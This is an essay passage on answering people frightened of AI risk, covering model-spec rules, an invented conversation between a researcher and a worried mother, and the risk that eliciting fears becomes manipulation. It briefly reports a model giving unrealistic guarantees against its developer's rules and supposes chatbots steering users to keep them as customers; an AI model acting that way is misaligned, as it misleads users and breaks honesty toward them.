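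None of these rules deals specifically with a user who is frightened of AI, and the one on optimism could lead the assistant to answer such a user poorly. That rule was to draw inspiration from the way technology has "consistently created more opportunities". A frightened user wants to know whether AI will be the exception, and an assistant that reasons from earlier technologies partly assumes that it won't be.

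Models also break the rules their developers write. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' rules and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees when it should have been rationally optimistic. Newer models may follow the rules more closely.

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025 and reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of the detailed style guidance, which had included the rule on optimism. Under the new version, models should be truthful about what they don't know, strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and consider the circumstances of the people affected.

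These values suit a conversation about fear, but they can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. A mother asking whether AI will kill her children is a hard case, because the kindest answer may not be the most honest one. Anthropic says in *Claude’s new constitution* that its constitution advises Claude on balancing honesty with compassion, which is the same problem in general terms.

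### What supports the advice

Some of the advice has support from research on other subjects, and some has only the experience of the people giving it.

| Advice | Who gives it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Listen first | Center for AI Safety | campaigners' experience; in an experiment on immigration, listening improved people's opinion of the speaker but not the persuasive effect of a story |
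| Say what you mean by "AI" | Conklin and colleagues | interviews showing that people use the word loosely |
| Don't open with the myth | Conklin and colleagues | little, since later research found that the order hardly matters |
| Question predictions stated as facts | Thriveworks | clinical experience, and research on therapy for other anxieties |
| Offer something to do | all three | experience |

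### A conversation with a frightened mother

The conversation below is invented. A mother comes up to an AI researcher after he gives a talk at a school.

"AI will kill us all in two years," she says.

"That's a frightening thing to believe," he says. "What did you hear that made you think so?"

"I saw a video. It said the experts put it at one in six, and that we've got two years."

"What did you take the one in six to mean?"

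"That one in six of the scientists say we'll all be dead by then. And they'd know."

"I think I recognise that number, and it means something else," he says. "In 2023, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a question about how likely it was that AI would wipe us out or take control away from us for good. The average answer was about one in six, but a few very high answers pulled that up. The middle answer was one in twenty. The two years weren't part of the question. I'd guess they came from a forecast of when AI will be able to do most of our work, but I'd have to see the video. Some people who build these systems do think the worst could happen by 2030, though most researchers don't say that it will."

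"So it's one in twenty, and nobody knows when," she says. "I wouldn't put my girls on a plane with those odds."

"Nor would I. The one in twenty is only an old guess, but it's high enough to take seriously. Is there something about the girls in particular?"

"The older one's eleven. She asked me if there was any point in studying for her exams. I said of course there was, and then I lay awake half the night because I didn't know if it was true."

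"I don't know what the world will be like when she's grown up, or which jobs there will be," he says. "I can't promise we'll keep these systems under control. But I'd tell her to study. If she does grow up in a world with AI in it, she'll be better off knowing how to read carefully and think for herself. I don't think you lied to her."

"So what do I do? Just wait?"

"You could ask her what she's heard. She may have seen the same video, or she may just hate exams. If you want to do something about the bigger question, you could write to your representative in Congress and ask who should check these systems before companies release them, though one letter won't settle it. If you're still lying awake in a couple of weeks, I'd suggest seeing your doctor, because you need to sleep whatever the odds are."

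### The same question with blanket reassurance

Another speaker might have answered her first sentence with general reassurance, and she would probably have thanked him and left. He might have said, "Oh, I wouldn't worry. People panic about every new technology. The companies test their models very carefully, and some brilliant people are working on it. We'll all be fine."

| Blanket reassurance | The longer conversation | What the difference does |
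|---|---|---|
| answers at once | asks what she heard | he learns about the video and the number |
| ignores the number | explains what it measured | she can spot the mistake when she next hears it |
| says people always panic | says that some builders of AI expect it could happen by 2030 | she won't feel deceived when she reads this elsewhere |
| "We'll all be fine" | says what he can't promise | he won't have to take it back |
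| never hears about her daughters | asks about them | he finds the question that kept her awake |
| gives her nothing to do | suggests a talk, a letter and a doctor | she has a next step for each of her problems |

The blanket reply takes ten seconds and might well calm her for the evening. The longer conversation leaves her better informed but perhaps no less afraid. She has learned that her figure was wrong, but also that the typical researcher gave a chance of one in twenty and that some insiders expect worse.

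The researcher roughly follows the order of the empathetic refutational interview, but he isn't trying to lead her to a particular decision. He asks what she took the number to mean because people can misread it in several ways. If she had already known that it was an average with no date attached, he would have had no misconception to correct and could have started by talking about her daughters.

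He also doesn't treat her fear for her daughters as a mistake. He separates the question he can help with, whether an eleven-year-old should study, from the one nobody can answer. His advice on studying is his opinion, but it makes sense in many possible futures, so it doesn't depend on his being right about extinction.

Her summary ("So it's one in twenty, and nobody knows when") shows him that she now thinks one in twenty is the true chance, so he tells her that it is only a guess. If she had just nodded, he would have needed to check her understanding by asking how she would explain the number to a friend.

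### When to stop explaining

An expert should stop explaining when the person keeps asking the same question although nothing new has happened. By then the answers may be feeding a habit of seeking reassurance. The expert can say so kindly, then talk about something else or go for a walk with them.

Professional help makes sense when the fear disrupts sleep, work or daily life, the signs that Thriveworks mentions. For a child, refusing to go to school would be a similar sign. Thriveworks has an interest in people starting therapy, but most doctors would give the same advice. If someone talks about suicide, the expert should address that before discussing the probability of extinction. In the United States, anyone can call the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at 988, and the expert should stay with the person during the call.

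How an expert suggests help matters, because "you should see someone" can sound like "you are imagining things". The researcher avoids this by telling the mother that she needs sleep whatever the odds are. A therapist can treat the sleeplessness without deciding who is right about AI.

### Adapting the method to a broadcast

Suppose a radio station now offers the researcher seven minutes. He can't ask listeners what they have heard, so he has to find out beforehand. The station could invite questions for two weeks. The people who write in are likely to be the most worried or the most interested, so he should also interview perhaps twenty people, including some who would never write to a radio station.

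He then sorts the answers by the belief or decision behind them. "Should my daughter bother with exams?" and "Is it worth training as an accountant?" belong together, although one came from a frightened mother and the other from a man choosing a course. A question about the one-in-six figure belongs with other questions about what experts think. Seven minutes is enough for about three groups. He should choose them by how many people share the concern and how much a good answer would help, because the most dramatic letters would fill the whole programme with extinction.

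On air, he says which kind of AI he means and reads out each question in the listener's own words, so people can tell whether it is theirs. He corrects the one-in-six figure as fully as he did for the mother. He says so when he has no answer. He should announce the subjects at the start, because some listeners will have a child in the car.

Before the broadcast, he can try his script on a few people and ask each of them to summarise it, as the mother did. If two of them think it means that one in twenty people will die, he needs to rewrite that part. He also can't tell when a listener has been awake all night, so he should end the programme by saying where people can get help. The station could then collect a second round of questions, since the first answers will have raised new ones.

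### Whether eliciting becomes manipulation

Someone who describes her fear to a stranger also shows the stranger how to influence her. The researcher now knows that the mother lies awake worrying about her elder daughter. After listening just as carefully, a campaigner could use that worry to get a donation, and an AI company's employee could use it to sell her a tutoring program.

The Center for AI Safety's list of which worries lead to which safety topics is a tactic, although the Center says that good conversations about AI don't need "any sort of tactics". People who use the list sincerely may still, without noticing, steer the translator away from the subject she wanted to discuss.

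The usual reply is that an honest listener must aim for accuracy and try to leave the other person with a truer picture, whether it makes her more worried or less. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told its assistant that its intention should be "never to persuade the user" but to reach a shared understanding. One way to test a listener's aim is to ask whether he would correct a mistake that made her too calm. If the mother had said, "The companies test everything, so there's no risk," the researcher should have asked the same questions and been willing to send her home more worried. He should also have been willing to tell her why he was asking.

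This reply is right but incomplete, because most campaigners already believe they are making people's beliefs more accurate. A speaker can also mislead with true statements, for example by quoting only the one in six or only the one in twenty. The researcher gives both figures. He should also have told the mother where she could look up the survey and who pays him, which he forgot to mention.

His suggestion that she write to Congress carries the same risk. He tells her to ask who should check AI systems, but leaves the answer to her. If he had given her a letter demanding a pause, he would have used her fear for her daughters to gain support for his own position.

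Chatbots make the objection harder to answer. A chatbot can ask millions of people what frightens them, and the company that runs it may keep the replies. Those people can't easily tell whether its answers are meant to inform them or to keep them as customers. Outside testers could find out more, for example by checking whether the chatbot corrects mistakes that make its maker look good as readily as those that make its maker look bad.
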